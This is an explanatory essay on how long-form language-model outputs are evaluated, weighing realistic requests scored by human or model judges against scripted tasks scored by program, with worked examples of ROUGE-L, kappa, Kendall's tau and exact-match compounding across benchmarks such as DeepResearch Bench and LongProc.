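# Realistic versus verifiable evaluation of long-form text from language models

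## Long-form generation, and what makes an evaluation realistic or verifiable

Long-form generation means producing a text of roughly a thousand to many thousands of tokens in response to one request. A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, about three quarters of an English word, so these texts run from a couple of pages to the length of a novella. Users ask for news articles, stories, research reports with citations, and clinical notes that summarize a consultation for the next doctor.

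Researchers define long-form generation differently. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, set the minimum at 4,000 tokens, which they estimate at about 2,600 words. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, set no minimum and count any free-form text except translations and code. About half of the 2025 papers at ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing, studied long-form generation by this wider definition. Users also seem to want long outputs. Wu and colleagues had a language model estimate how long an answer each of 100,000 real requests called for. In its estimates, requests for 4,000 to 8,000 words of output were nearly 15 times as common as inputs of that length.

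Researchers build benchmarks to measure how well a model does this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric (a rule that turns outputs into a score) that together represent a phenomenon of interest. Their example is GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the known one. Most of the difficulty in evaluating long texts arises because a clinical note or a short story usually has no known answer to match.

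### Realistic and verifiable

An evaluation is realistic to the extent that its request, its materials and its standard of success resemble those of actual users. A benchmark can be realistic in one of these respects but not another. For example, it might give a model a genuine patient record and ask it to list every third medication, which no clinician would request. Open-ended requests can also be unrealistic. The free-form tasks in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) include novels, and the sample instruction is one that few people seem likely to send. It asks for a novel about someone called Jeff, with a set number of chapters and a minimum word count for each. The benchmark's tasks run up to 500 chapters.

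A score is verifiable to the extent that another party can recompute it from a fixed rule or answer, without relying on an overall opinion.

The most verifiable evaluations use a program to apply a rule. In *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025), models receive a list of one-way connections between cities and must give the route from one city to another. Each city has only one way out, so there is only one correct route, and a program compares the model's route with it. Anyone who runs the program on the same output gets the same result.

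A program can also compare the output with a reference, usually an answer or document that people wrote. When the reference is a table of facts, this is nearly as reliable as checking a rule. When it is an essay, the traditional method is to count overlapping words and phrases, as the metric ROUGE does. The count is repeatable, but it may not reflect quality well. *GEIS* (2026), which describes a system for writing long articles, explains that an article often has no single reference answer and may be valid under several outlines. A good article that follows a different outline from the reference will share fewer words with it and score lower.

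A yes or no from a judge is verifiable in a still looser sense. A judge is a language model that scores texts, compares them or decides whether a text meets a criterion, and human raters are people who do the same work. If the criterion is "the report gives the average deal size", a second party can rerun the judge, though a different judge might occasionally return a different verdict. The verdict is narrow enough to dispute, since a reader can check the report for that figure.

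The least verifiable form of evaluation is a judge's overall score, such as 7 out of 10 for the whole text. Nobody can recompute the score, so a reader who doubts it can only ask for another opinion.

Benchmark builders have mostly favored scoring that is easy to verify. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, while 17.1% used language-model judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, so they are only weak evidence about how long texts are evaluated.

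### Why the two aims pull apart

According to *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), existing benchmarks for long texts either use real-world queries and score the responses with "hard-to-verify metrics", or use synthetic tasks that are easy to score but miss the complications of real work. A synthetic task is one whose materials and correct answer came from a script or a model. The paper offers its own benchmark as a way to get both realism and verifiability.

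Why should there be a dilemma at all? Spelled out, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A realistic request for a long text has many good answers, and nobody can list them beforehand.
2. A program can recognise only what somebody specified beforehand.
3. So scoring answers to a realistic request takes judgement, from a person or from a judge.
4. An evaluator who wants to avoid judgement has to narrow the request until somebody can specify what counts as correct.
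5. The narrowed request is a different task, and usually one that fewer people would set.

*From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) contrasts searching for one hidden fact with "deep research", where a system searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. Deep research allows more than one path to an answer and more than one acceptable answer. According to the paper, such tasks are hard to set because the research target has no bounds if the scope is too broad, and the task "collapses into a checklist" if the scope is too narrow.

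This narrowing also happens in practice. The experts who wrote prompts for *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark on the factual accuracy of research reports, were told to make every prompt verifiable and to avoid questions about the future ("predict trends"), questions of opinion ("is X good?") and requests such as proposing novel experiments without established evidence. The rule is sensible for a benchmark about facts, but people often ask research tools for forecasts and opinions, and a benchmark built this way doesn't measure how well the tools handle those requests.

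Still, the weakest step in the argument is the claim about real requests, because some real work has output that a program can check. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that mathematicians run model-written proofs through the proof checker Lean, and programmers test model-written code with unit tests (small programs that check that the code does what it should). Ye and colleagues include a task that turns real web pages into tables, for instance listing the title, year, genre and rating of every film on a page of search results. People want such tables, and a program can compare the rows with a hand-made answer.

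Specifying beforehand what a program should check can mean writing down a property rather than the answer itself. The program then accepts any output with that property, including ones nobody thought of. In the travel-planning task of Ye and colleagues, the program checks whether the proposed trip satisfies the constraints on dates and flights. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes the related point that checking gets much easier if someone prepares an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance. So the obstacle is that nobody knows how to write "useful" or "well argued" as a property a program can test, not that a request has many good answers.

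The effort of checking matters too, even where every statement in a text is plainly true or false. Wei lists five things that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A long report does badly on nearly all of these. Wei gives fact-checking an essay as an example of verification that may take longer than the task itself.

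Finally, sometimes only part of a long text can be checked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do research, notes that one benchmark for research reports scores the quality of the report separately from the accuracy of its citations. According to the survey, a report can do well on quality while some of its citations remain unverifiable. It seems just as possible for a report to be poor even though all its citations are accurate.

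With those corrections, the argument supports a weaker claim than impossibility. Users care about some qualities of long texts that no one can yet reduce to a rule, and a benchmark that scores only by rule will miss them. How much this matters depends on how much of a text's value lies in those qualities, which is almost none for a table of films but may be nearly all for a short story.

### One sales table, three requests

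A table might list 200 sales from one month, with the date, city, salesperson, product and price of each. Here are three things an evaluator could ask a model to do with it.

"Write a useful report on this sales table" is close to what a manager would say. One good report might open with the fact that only 6 of 20 salespeople met their targets. Another might open with a single product that brought in a tenth of the revenue, and discuss what would happen if a competitor undercut it. Choosing what to lead with is a large part of writing a report, and this request tests that choice. But someone has to judge whether the report is useful, and two managers could disagree without either being wrong. If an evaluator publishes an average score of 7.4, outsiders can check very little about it.

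LongWeave has a sales task close to "Write a report that answers these twelve questions", though its published example has twenty questions. A script works out the target answers from the table for questions such as "Who was the top sales representative by revenue and what was their contribution?" For each question, the judge decides whether the report offers an answer and whether that answer agrees with the target. A report that names the wrong salesperson offers an answer, but an incorrect one. If a report is scored as answering eleven of the twelve questions, nine of them correctly, anyone with the table can check which two answers were wrong.

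Marking still requires some judgement, because the instructions to LongWeave's judge allow differences of phrasing and accept numbers that are "reasonably close", which leaves the judge to decide what is close. The bigger loss is that the evaluator has now chosen what the report should cover. A dull report that answers the twelve questions in order gets full marks, and one that also spots a thirteenth fact that would have changed the manager's plans gets nothing extra. The evaluator could instead keep the open request and use the twelve questions as a private marking list. That makes the request realistic again, but risks failing a report whose author picked twelve other good findings.

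A program can check the response to "Output the column totals as a table" by adding up the columns and comparing the cells, so no judge is needed. But the request no longer involves any writing, a spreadsheet can already do it, and the output is short. To get back to several thousand tokens, the evaluator would have to ask for something like a total for each of the 20 salespeople on each of 30 days, which makes 600 entries. Getting all 600 right would show that a model can add and keep its place over a long output, which is useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether the model writes good reports.

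### Reliability, validity and measures of agreement

Low reliability and low validity are often confused. Reliability is the degree to which repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same score. Validity is the degree to which the score measures the quality it is said to measure. High reliability does not guarantee validity. A word count is about as reliable as a score can be, but as Wu and colleagues observe, it gives little or no insight into the quality of the text. The overall mark for a "useful report" is meant to measure the right quality, but it may vary from one grader to the next. Low reliability limits validity, because a score that is mostly noise can't measure anything well.

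Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for how far a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Two narrower kinds of validity matter for long texts. Ecological validity is how relevant the test is to real-world settings, which is close to realism as defined above. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts later performance. Of the benchmarks in their review, 53.4% came with some evidence for construct validity.

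Researchers usually assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and three statistics come up again and again.

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the experts'. It is easy to interpret but can be misleading. If the experts find that 70% of the criteria are satisfied, a judge that always answers "yes" without reading anything is 70% accurate.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, such as a benchmark's ranking of some models and experts' ranking of the same models. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of models that both rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and the experts rank them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (B and C), so tau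 is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 when the orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It doesn't account for the size of the gaps between models, so a pair that is practically tied counts as much as a pair that is far apart.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. Let two graders each decide whether a set of reports meets a criterion, with these results:

| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met | Total |
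|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: met | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Grader A: not met | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

They agree on 60% + 20% = 80% of the items. But each says "met" 70% of the time, so even if both were answering at random at that rate they would both say "met" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both say "not met" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

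$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that always answers "yes" gets 0, despite its 70% accuracy.

Real cases can look much like this one. When Mei and colleagues trained contributors to code research papers, the contributors matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, they matched on 69%, with a kappa of 0.52. More options mean fewer matches by chance, so the lower percentage reflects about the same level of skill. Comparing raw percentages across different kinds of question is therefore misleading.

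Kappa can be misleading when nearly every report meets a criterion. If two graders each say "met" 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5%, so agreement on 92% of items gives a kappa of about 0.16. This low figure may only mean that the sample had too few failures to show whether the graders can tell a failure from a success.

Mei and colleagues also warn against treating agreement by itself as proof of a good evaluation. Disagreement can come from unclear instructions or from real differences in what people value in a text, and better instructions would fix only the first. For a criterion like "useful", it is often hard to tell which is the cause.

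## Scoring answers to real requests as a whole

One way to deal with the tension between realism and verifiability is to keep the requests people actually make and accept that a person or a model has to judge the answers. Someone choosing a tool to write market reports wants to know which one writes better reports. Scoring whole reports measures this, even if the scores are noisy. An exact score on a constructed task is useful to the buyer only if it correlates with the quality of the reports.

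Some qualities also belong only to a whole text. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) list overall organization, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth across several subtopics. A report whose sentences are all true can still repeat its main point in three sections or bury it on the ninth page, and checking each sentence separately won't reveal either problem. Such checks also miss insight, like the thirteenth finding in the sales report, which no marking list included. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) add that tests of isolated skills such as web browsing don't show how well a system does the whole job.

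On this view, the evaluator should get judgements that competent people would agree with. Researchers taking this approach have mostly tried to find ways to get such judgements cheaply.

### Word overlap

The oldest shortcut is word overlap with a reference. ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, ignoring any words in between. If that series has $\ell$ words, the output has $m$ and the reference has $n$, the usual score is

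$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Identical texts score 1, which researchers usually report as 100. Suppose the reference is "boats are white because white paint reflects heat". The answer "white paint keeps boats cool because it reflects heat" shares four words with the reference in the same order and scores 8/17, reported as 47. The answer "boats are white because white paint attracts heat" is false but scores 88.

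Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed that this problem extends beyond toy examples. They built a system for ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system looked up Wikipedia passages and wrote a paragraph-length answer, and it topped the public leaderboard. They then used the same metric to score some answers that should have done very badly and some that should have done very well.

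| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Earlier system (RAG) | 16.1 |
| Random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| Earlier system (BART + DPR) | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |

Copying out the question scored higher than both earlier systems, and the new system scored higher than human answers. But when raters saw the new system's answer next to the longest human answer, they preferred the human one in 68% of 203 comparisons, preferred the system's in 14%, and called the rest ties.

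Human answers may have scored low partly because Reddit users can read the existing answers before they write and may avoid repeating them. Human answers to one question would then overlap less than independent answers would. That doesn't explain why the copied question scored so well.

ROUGE-L also failed to detect a serious fault in the system, which apparently did not use its retrieved passages at all. When Krishna and colleagues replaced those passages with random ones, the score barely changed (24.4 to 24.2), and raters had little preference between the two sets of answers. At least 81% of the test questions had a close paraphrase in the training data, which probably helped the system answer without the passages.

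ELI5 answers are short for long-form generation. The system's answers averaged 187 words. There is little reason to expect ROUGE-L to do better on longer texts. In *HelloBench*, Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) later compared several metrics with human scores for summaries of long documents and found a rank correlation of −0.06 for ROUGE-L, too close to zero to distinguish from no relation.

### Asking people which answer is better

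Most raters in the ELI5 study were computer science graduate students, and the questions ranged over history, politics and biology, so they often couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. The hardest answers to judge were partly right and then contradicted or repeated themselves. The raters also found the answers tiring to read because of their length. Each pair took about two minutes of careful reading, and a research report is many times as long as one of these answers.

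Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields to choose between two answers to a question and write a paragraph explaining the choice. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and produced 260 judgements on 140 pairs. In 75 of the pairs, one answer was a popular human answer and the other came from a version of GPT-3. The specialists preferred the model's answer 62% of the time on average across the fields, ranging from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history, where the human answers were longest.

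The explanations are more informative than the totals. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 cases for experts and 6 for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers more often based their choices on conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to assess without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups. The two groups saw different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

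Experts also disagreed with each other. In the four fields that had more than one expert, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that allows more than two graders, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall score isn't meaningful, because experts weigh aspects like completeness and conciseness differently, and they recommend scoring each aspect separately. That conclusion seems too strong, because pairs of experts agreed about 80% of the time, so they partly share a preference that an overall score can measure. A reader who has to pick one of two reports must also weigh the aspects somehow. But the disagreement does show that any overall score depends on how the aspects are weighted, and that reasonable people would weight them differently.

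The same study tested 12 automatic metrics against human preferences. The best metric on the experts' pairs was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on earlier human choices, which picked the experts' favorite 69% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the experts 68% of the time. That rule matched people's choices only 48% to 61% of the time on comparisons from other projects, so the preference for longer answers isn't universal. Still, a method can agree with experts quite often while measuring something as crude as length.

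### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

Half an hour of a specialist's time per question is too much for testing dozens of models, so researchers began using language models as judges. Chen and colleagues distinguish three formats. In each, the judge receives the original request and instructions, sometimes with criteria or a reference. It reads one or more texts, usually writes an explanation, and gives a verdict in a fixed form that a program can extract.

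In pointwise judging, the judge scores or labels one text at a time, and the evaluator averages the results over all requests. The judge reads each text only once, and adding a new model doesn't require regrading the old ones. However, Du and colleagues found in early experiments that judges scoring research reports one at a time tended to give them all high scores, which hid real differences.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges can favor a text because of its position, so Chen and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. To rank many models, the evaluator counts wins or fits ratings such as Elo, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side will win. With a gap of 100 points, it wins about 64% of the time. Comparing every pair of ten models in both orders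 takes 90 judgements per request, while pointwise scoring takes ten.

In listwise judging, the judge receives all the candidates together and returns a ranking or a set of scores. This requires fewer calls, but each one is very long. The scientific surveys in Chen and colleagues' collection average 28,758 tokens and there are four per topic, so a judge has to read about 115,000 tokens to rank them.

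### How real the requests are

Four well-known benchmarks use judges in these ways, and their requests are real to different degrees.

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongBench-Write, a set of 120 user writing requests, half in Chinese and half in English. Every request includes a word count, which makes length easy to score but makes the set less typical. In one large log of conversations, users explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words in only a little over 1% of prompts.

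HelloBench draws on the widest range of real sources. Its 647 requests include 200 recent questions from Quora, 147 chats in which a real user received an answer of over 1,000 words, and about 80 stories from a Reddit forum for the model to continue, imitate or restyle. The rest are documents to summarize and prompts for essays, stories and screenplays. However, Que and colleagues added their own instructions to this material, such as a line asking for an article long enough to explore the topic thoroughly.

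Real users' queries determined only the mix of topics in DeepResearch Bench. Du and colleagues started with 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search, and used a model to pick out the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a report. They set the number of tasks in each of 22 fields according to how these queries were distributed. Experts with a doctorate or more than five years of experience then proposed new tasks, and the team kept 100, aiming for difficult ones.

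For *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) had two language models draft requests in 100 subdomains, from legal opinions to white papers, and add demands about style, format or length. Thirty annotators found source materials such as public financial statements, and five experts rewrote requests that seemed ambiguous or unrealistic. The finished requests resemble office work, often with long attachments, but they are imitations of real requests, written by models and edited by people.

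| Benchmark | Requests | Length of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Write | 120 | Requested length: median 1,550 words, mean 2,772 |
| HelloBench | 647 | About 1,000 words from most 2024 models |
| WritingBench | 1,239 | Up to about 3,000 tokens from most early-2025 models |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 | Median about 9,600 tokens, in 200 published Chinese reports |

Many outputs in the first three benchmarks barely count as long, so a judge's good performance on HelloBench is weak evidence that it would work on research reports.

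### From judgements to a score

LongBench-Write has the simplest scoring. Half the score is a formula for length. If the request asks for $l$ words and the model writes $l'$, the length score is

$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{l'/l - 1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l' > l \\[4pt] 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{l/l' - 1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l' \le l \end{cases}$$

Length counts for half of the total score. A text twice as long as requested gets 67 for length, and one half as long gets 50, because Bai and colleagues considered short texts the worse problem. The other half of the total comes from GPT-4o, which judges each text on its own and gives 1 to 5 points each for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. It is instructed to ignore length.

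Anyone can recompute the length score, but the choice to weight length and quality equally can change which model wins. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o scored 65.3 for length and 91.8 for quality, while a small model that Bai and colleagues had trained to write at length scored 82.6 and 85.4. The small model won overall, 84.0 to 78.6, but GPT-4o would have won if length had counted for less than about 27% of the total. GPT-4o was also grading its own answers, as Bai and colleagues point out. The highest score in the *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) comparison was 86.3, from another model trained specifically for long writing.

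HelloBench tries to learn the weights from people. For each type of request, Que and colleagues wrote four to six yes-or-no questions about the response. Five annotators answered these questions for a sample of outputs and also gave each output an overall score. A linear regression then found the weights $w_i$ that best reproduce the overall score $y$ from the answers $x_i$:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

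For example, if annotators' overall scores drop sharply whenever a story repeats itself, the question about repetition gets a large weight. Once the weights are fitted, the annotators are no longer needed. A judge answers each question on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and the weights combine its answers into a total. Que and colleagues rescale this total so that −300 is the lowest score, 0 means "acceptable" and 100 is perfect.

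On summaries, this method had a rank correlation of 0.32 with human scores, compared with 0.26 for a plain average of the judge's answers and 0.08 for asking the judge directly for a mark out of 10. Breaking up the judgement helped a good deal and fitting the weights helped a little more, but the correlation was still low.

The two benchmarks also give very different scores to responses that are far too short. On LongBench-Write's longest requests, which asked for 8,000 words on average, GPT-4o wrote about 1,550 words and still got 85.3 for quality. When Que and colleagues required at least 16,000 words, a later version of GPT-4o wrote about 1,370, and its score fell from 48 to −137. Someone who had asked for a long report would probably find the second score more accurate.

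WritingBench replaces fixed questions with five criteria that a model writes for each request, along with descriptions of what different scores mean. A judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, with a justification, and the average is the response's total score. To test this method, five trained annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge, agreed with them 87% of the time when it used the criteria written for each request, 65% with one fixed set for all requests, and 59% with sets that experts had written for each domain. The experts' criteria did worst, but each set had to cover a whole domain, and documents in the same domain, such as a legal opinion and a contract, need different things.

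To save money, Wu, Mei and colleagues also trained a small model to do the scoring, and it agreed with the annotators 83% of the time. They report its input limit as 2,048 tokens. If that figure is right, the longest responses can't have fit in full.

DeepResearch Bench combines several of these ideas in a method called RACE, which works as follows.

1. The judge decides how much comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability should each count for this task. It does this several times, and the program averages the weights.
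2. Within each of the four dimensions, the judge writes specific criteria and gives them weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
4. The weights turn these scores into one total for the report, $S$, and one for the reference, $S_{\text{ref}}$.
5. The final score is $S/(S+S_{\text{ref}})$, times 100.

A report as good as the reference therefore gets 50. Google's Gemini Deep Research generated the references in April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Gemini Deep Research scored 48.9 in the original results, which is expected because its reports were compared with references from more or less the same system. OpenAI's system got 47.0. A separate measure counts how many of a report's citations support the statements they accompany.

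Scores have risen a lot since then. In April 2026 the project's page, *deep research bench*, listed Xiaoyi DeepResearch first with 57.00 and Cellcog Max second with 56.67. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 58.03 for their system, DuMate-DeepResearch. A score of 57 means the judge gave the report about a third more points than the reference. Scores can't go much higher, because if the reference gets 7 points out of 10, even a perfect report would score only 100 × 10/17, or 58.8.

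Du and colleagues tested RACE on the 50 Chinese tasks, with reports from four systems and three experts per task. RACE agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, while the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%. A judge that always sided with the majority when three experts split would also agree with them more often than they agree with each other, so RACE's higher figure doesn't show that it is better than an expert. RACE did improve on simply asking for a score, which reached 58.9%, but almost none of the improvement came from its elaborate weighting. Removing the weights lowered agreement only to 71.1%, while removing the reference report lowered it to 66.6%.

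### What a reader cannot check

If one system scores 57 and another scores 55, a reader might want to know what in the reports caused the difference. Scores on separate criteria and written justifications narrow this down, but both come from the judge, and neither proves which features of the text affected its scores.

Bai and colleagues, for example, built a procedure that makes GPT-4o plan a long text and then write it paragraph by paragraph, which increased its outputs from about 2,000 words to as many as 20,000. On LongBench-Write, the judge's marks for breadth and depth rose from 78.1 to 83.1, while its marks for clarity fell from 93.8 to 89.6. The longer texts may have covered more ground, or the judge may have rewarded length despite the instruction to ignore it. The scores would be the same either way, so someone would have to read the texts to find out, and the judge was used to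 avoid that work.

Some later work tries to make the verdicts easier to inspect. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) refines the DeepResearch Bench prompts and adds structured checklists to make scores more precise and reproducible. In other work, experts write detailed criteria for each task in advance.

A different judge might have ranked the two systems differently, even if both judges agree well with experts. If two judges each match the experts on 71% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, they will match each other on only about 59%. Real judges probably share some mistakes, so they likely agree more often than that, but Chen and colleagues found that the reliability of current judges on long texts varies considerably by type of task. In WritingBench's test, changing the judge from ChatGPT to Claude, with the same method for producing criteria, raised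 agreement with the annotators from 79% to 87%.

In spring 2026, the maintainers of DeepResearch Bench announced that they would list scores from different judge models on separate leaderboards. From June, they would also stop accepting results scored by the old judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and retire the old rankings. The old judge and its replacement score on different scales, so a 57 from one can't be compared with a 57 from the other, even for the same hundred reports.

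## Setting tasks with an output that a program can check

When the maintainers of a leaderboard change the judge, they have to discard the old scores. Evaluators can avoid this by setting tasks where a program, rather than a judge, compares the output with a known answer. The program will give the same output the same score in five years as it does today, and it costs almost nothing per text.

Scripts can usually generate the tasks as well, so the evaluator can set their length and difficulty. This is hard with real requests, because someone who asks for a longer report usually also wants it to cover more material. When an output is wrong, the program can often find exactly where the error is.

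Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, had 15 models carry out lists of arithmetic steps. Each step combines two earlier values, for instance by multiplying them, and the model has to report the last value. Average accuracy fell from 63% on lists of 5 steps to 20% on lists of 95. A program checked the last value and also recomputed each step from the model's own earlier values to find the first mistake. Among models that wrote out their steps, the share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% to 28%. Separately from the number of steps, letting a step use values from up to seven steps back instead of one lowered average accuracy by about 24 points.

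An exact score can still measure the wrong thing. Some of these lists contain only multiplications. If the inputs are between 10 and 100, 95 multiplications produce a number with about a hundred digits or more, and the model's answer must match it to three decimal places. A model could fail this test without losing its place in the list. The step-by-step check is less vulnerable because it tolerates errors of 0.1%.

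### How LongProc works

LongProc, the benchmark that includes the city-route task, applies the same idea to longer and more varied outputs. In each task, Ye and colleagues give the model some material and a procedure to follow. The correct output is a series of entries, such as the rows of a table or the legs of a journey, and each one follows from what came before:

$$y_i^* = \pi(\mathbf{X},\ y_1^*,\ y_2^*,\ \dots,\ y_{i-1}^*)$$

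Here $\mathbf{X}$ is the material, $\pi$ is the procedure and $y_i^*$ is the correct entry at position $i$. Given the material and the earlier entries, only one next entry is correct, so a script can write out the whole answer before any model sees the task. For example, if the model has to find the route from Lille to Bromsgrove and the only connection out of Lille is a ferry to Abingdon, the first entry must be that ferry. The second must be the only connection out of Abingdon, a bus to Augsburg, and so on.

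There are six tasks, and each has its own scoring rule.

| Task | What the model does | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| HTML to TSV | Turns the listings on a web page into a table | Correct rows, combined into an F1 score |
| Pseudocode to code | Translates a program into C++ line by line | Whether the code passes every unit test |
| Path traversal | Writes out the route between two cities | Exact match with the full route |
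| Theory-of-mind tracking | Records, after every event in a story, where a character believes an object is | Exact match with the full record |
| Countdown | Combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target | Whether the equations are correct and reach the target |
| Travel planning | Plans a trip through several cities | Whether the plan satisfies every constraint |

An F1 score penalizes both missing rows and wrong ones. It combines precision, the share of the model's rows that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct rows that the model found:

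$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a page lists 100 films and the model writes 80 rows, 72 of them correct, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.72 and F1 is 0.80. A row is correct only if every cell matches, although the program ignores capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces.

Countdown and travel planning test long writing less than they seem to. The model is prompted to write out a systematic search, trying options and backing out of dead ends, and this search makes up most of the output. But the program scores only the final solution, which in Countdown can be as short as three equations, so a model that searches carelessly but happens to find a valid answer gets full marks. Ye and colleagues leave the search unscored because it can vary more between models.

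The web-page task comes closest to being both realistic and verifiable. Ye and colleagues selected 56 real websites from an earlier collection, removed the scripts and styling, and made the correct tables by hand wherever automatic extraction failed. In one prompt, the model must list the name, address, type and phone number of every independent garage on a page of listings. The request already determines what belongs in the list, so nobody had to narrow it to make the output checkable. However, they chose only sites with table-like content and enough rows, so the task shows that such jobs exist but not that they are common.

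### Results by length

Ye and colleagues sorted the tasks into three levels, with outputs of up to about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and tested 23 models. These are average scores for five of them:

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 83.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 57.5 | 22.0 |
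| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 |

The averages at different lengths cover slightly different tasks, because travel planning has no 500-token level and the code task has no 8,000-token level. But GPT-4o's score also fell with length in every individual task. At the hardest level, team members who hadn't helped create the problems tried 35 from Countdown and 35 from travel planning. They solved 100% of the Countdown problems and 91% of the travel planning problems, while GPT-4o solved 69% and 14% of the same problems.

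Because the correct answer is known, the team could also sort the mistakes by type. Of 20 errors GPT-4o made on long web pages, 8 came from skipping rows or stopping early and 7 from inventing details, such as a wrong street name in an address. A judge reading a table of several thousand tokens could easily miss such an error. Of 20 failed travel plans, 10 included direct flights that didn't exist.

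### What exact match rewards

From the shortest level to the longest, GPT-4o's score fell from 87 to 65 on the web-page task and from 100 to 0 on theory-of-mind tracking. Tracking may be harder at length, but its scoring is also stricter, since a record with one wrong entry receives no credit, while a table with a few wrong rows loses only a few points.

Suppose that a task has 200 steps and that a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets them all right is

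$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

On average, 198 of the 200 steps are correct, but exact match gives the model a score of only 13%. Small changes in reliability have large effects:

| Reliability per step | Chance that all 200 steps are correct | Length at which the chance falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 13% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 82% | about 693 steps |

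*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. A constant error rate would also produce a steep fall in exact-match scores between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, so such a fall doesn't by itself show that a model gets worse as it writes.

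In practice the error rate usually isn't constant. Ye and colleagues assumed it was when they extrapolated from scores at shorter lengths, and most models did worse than predicted. They also gave models the correct first part of an output and asked them to continue. Accuracy was still lower in later parts, so early mistakes don't fully explain the decline.

Early mistakes do matter, though. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more often the models went wrong at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

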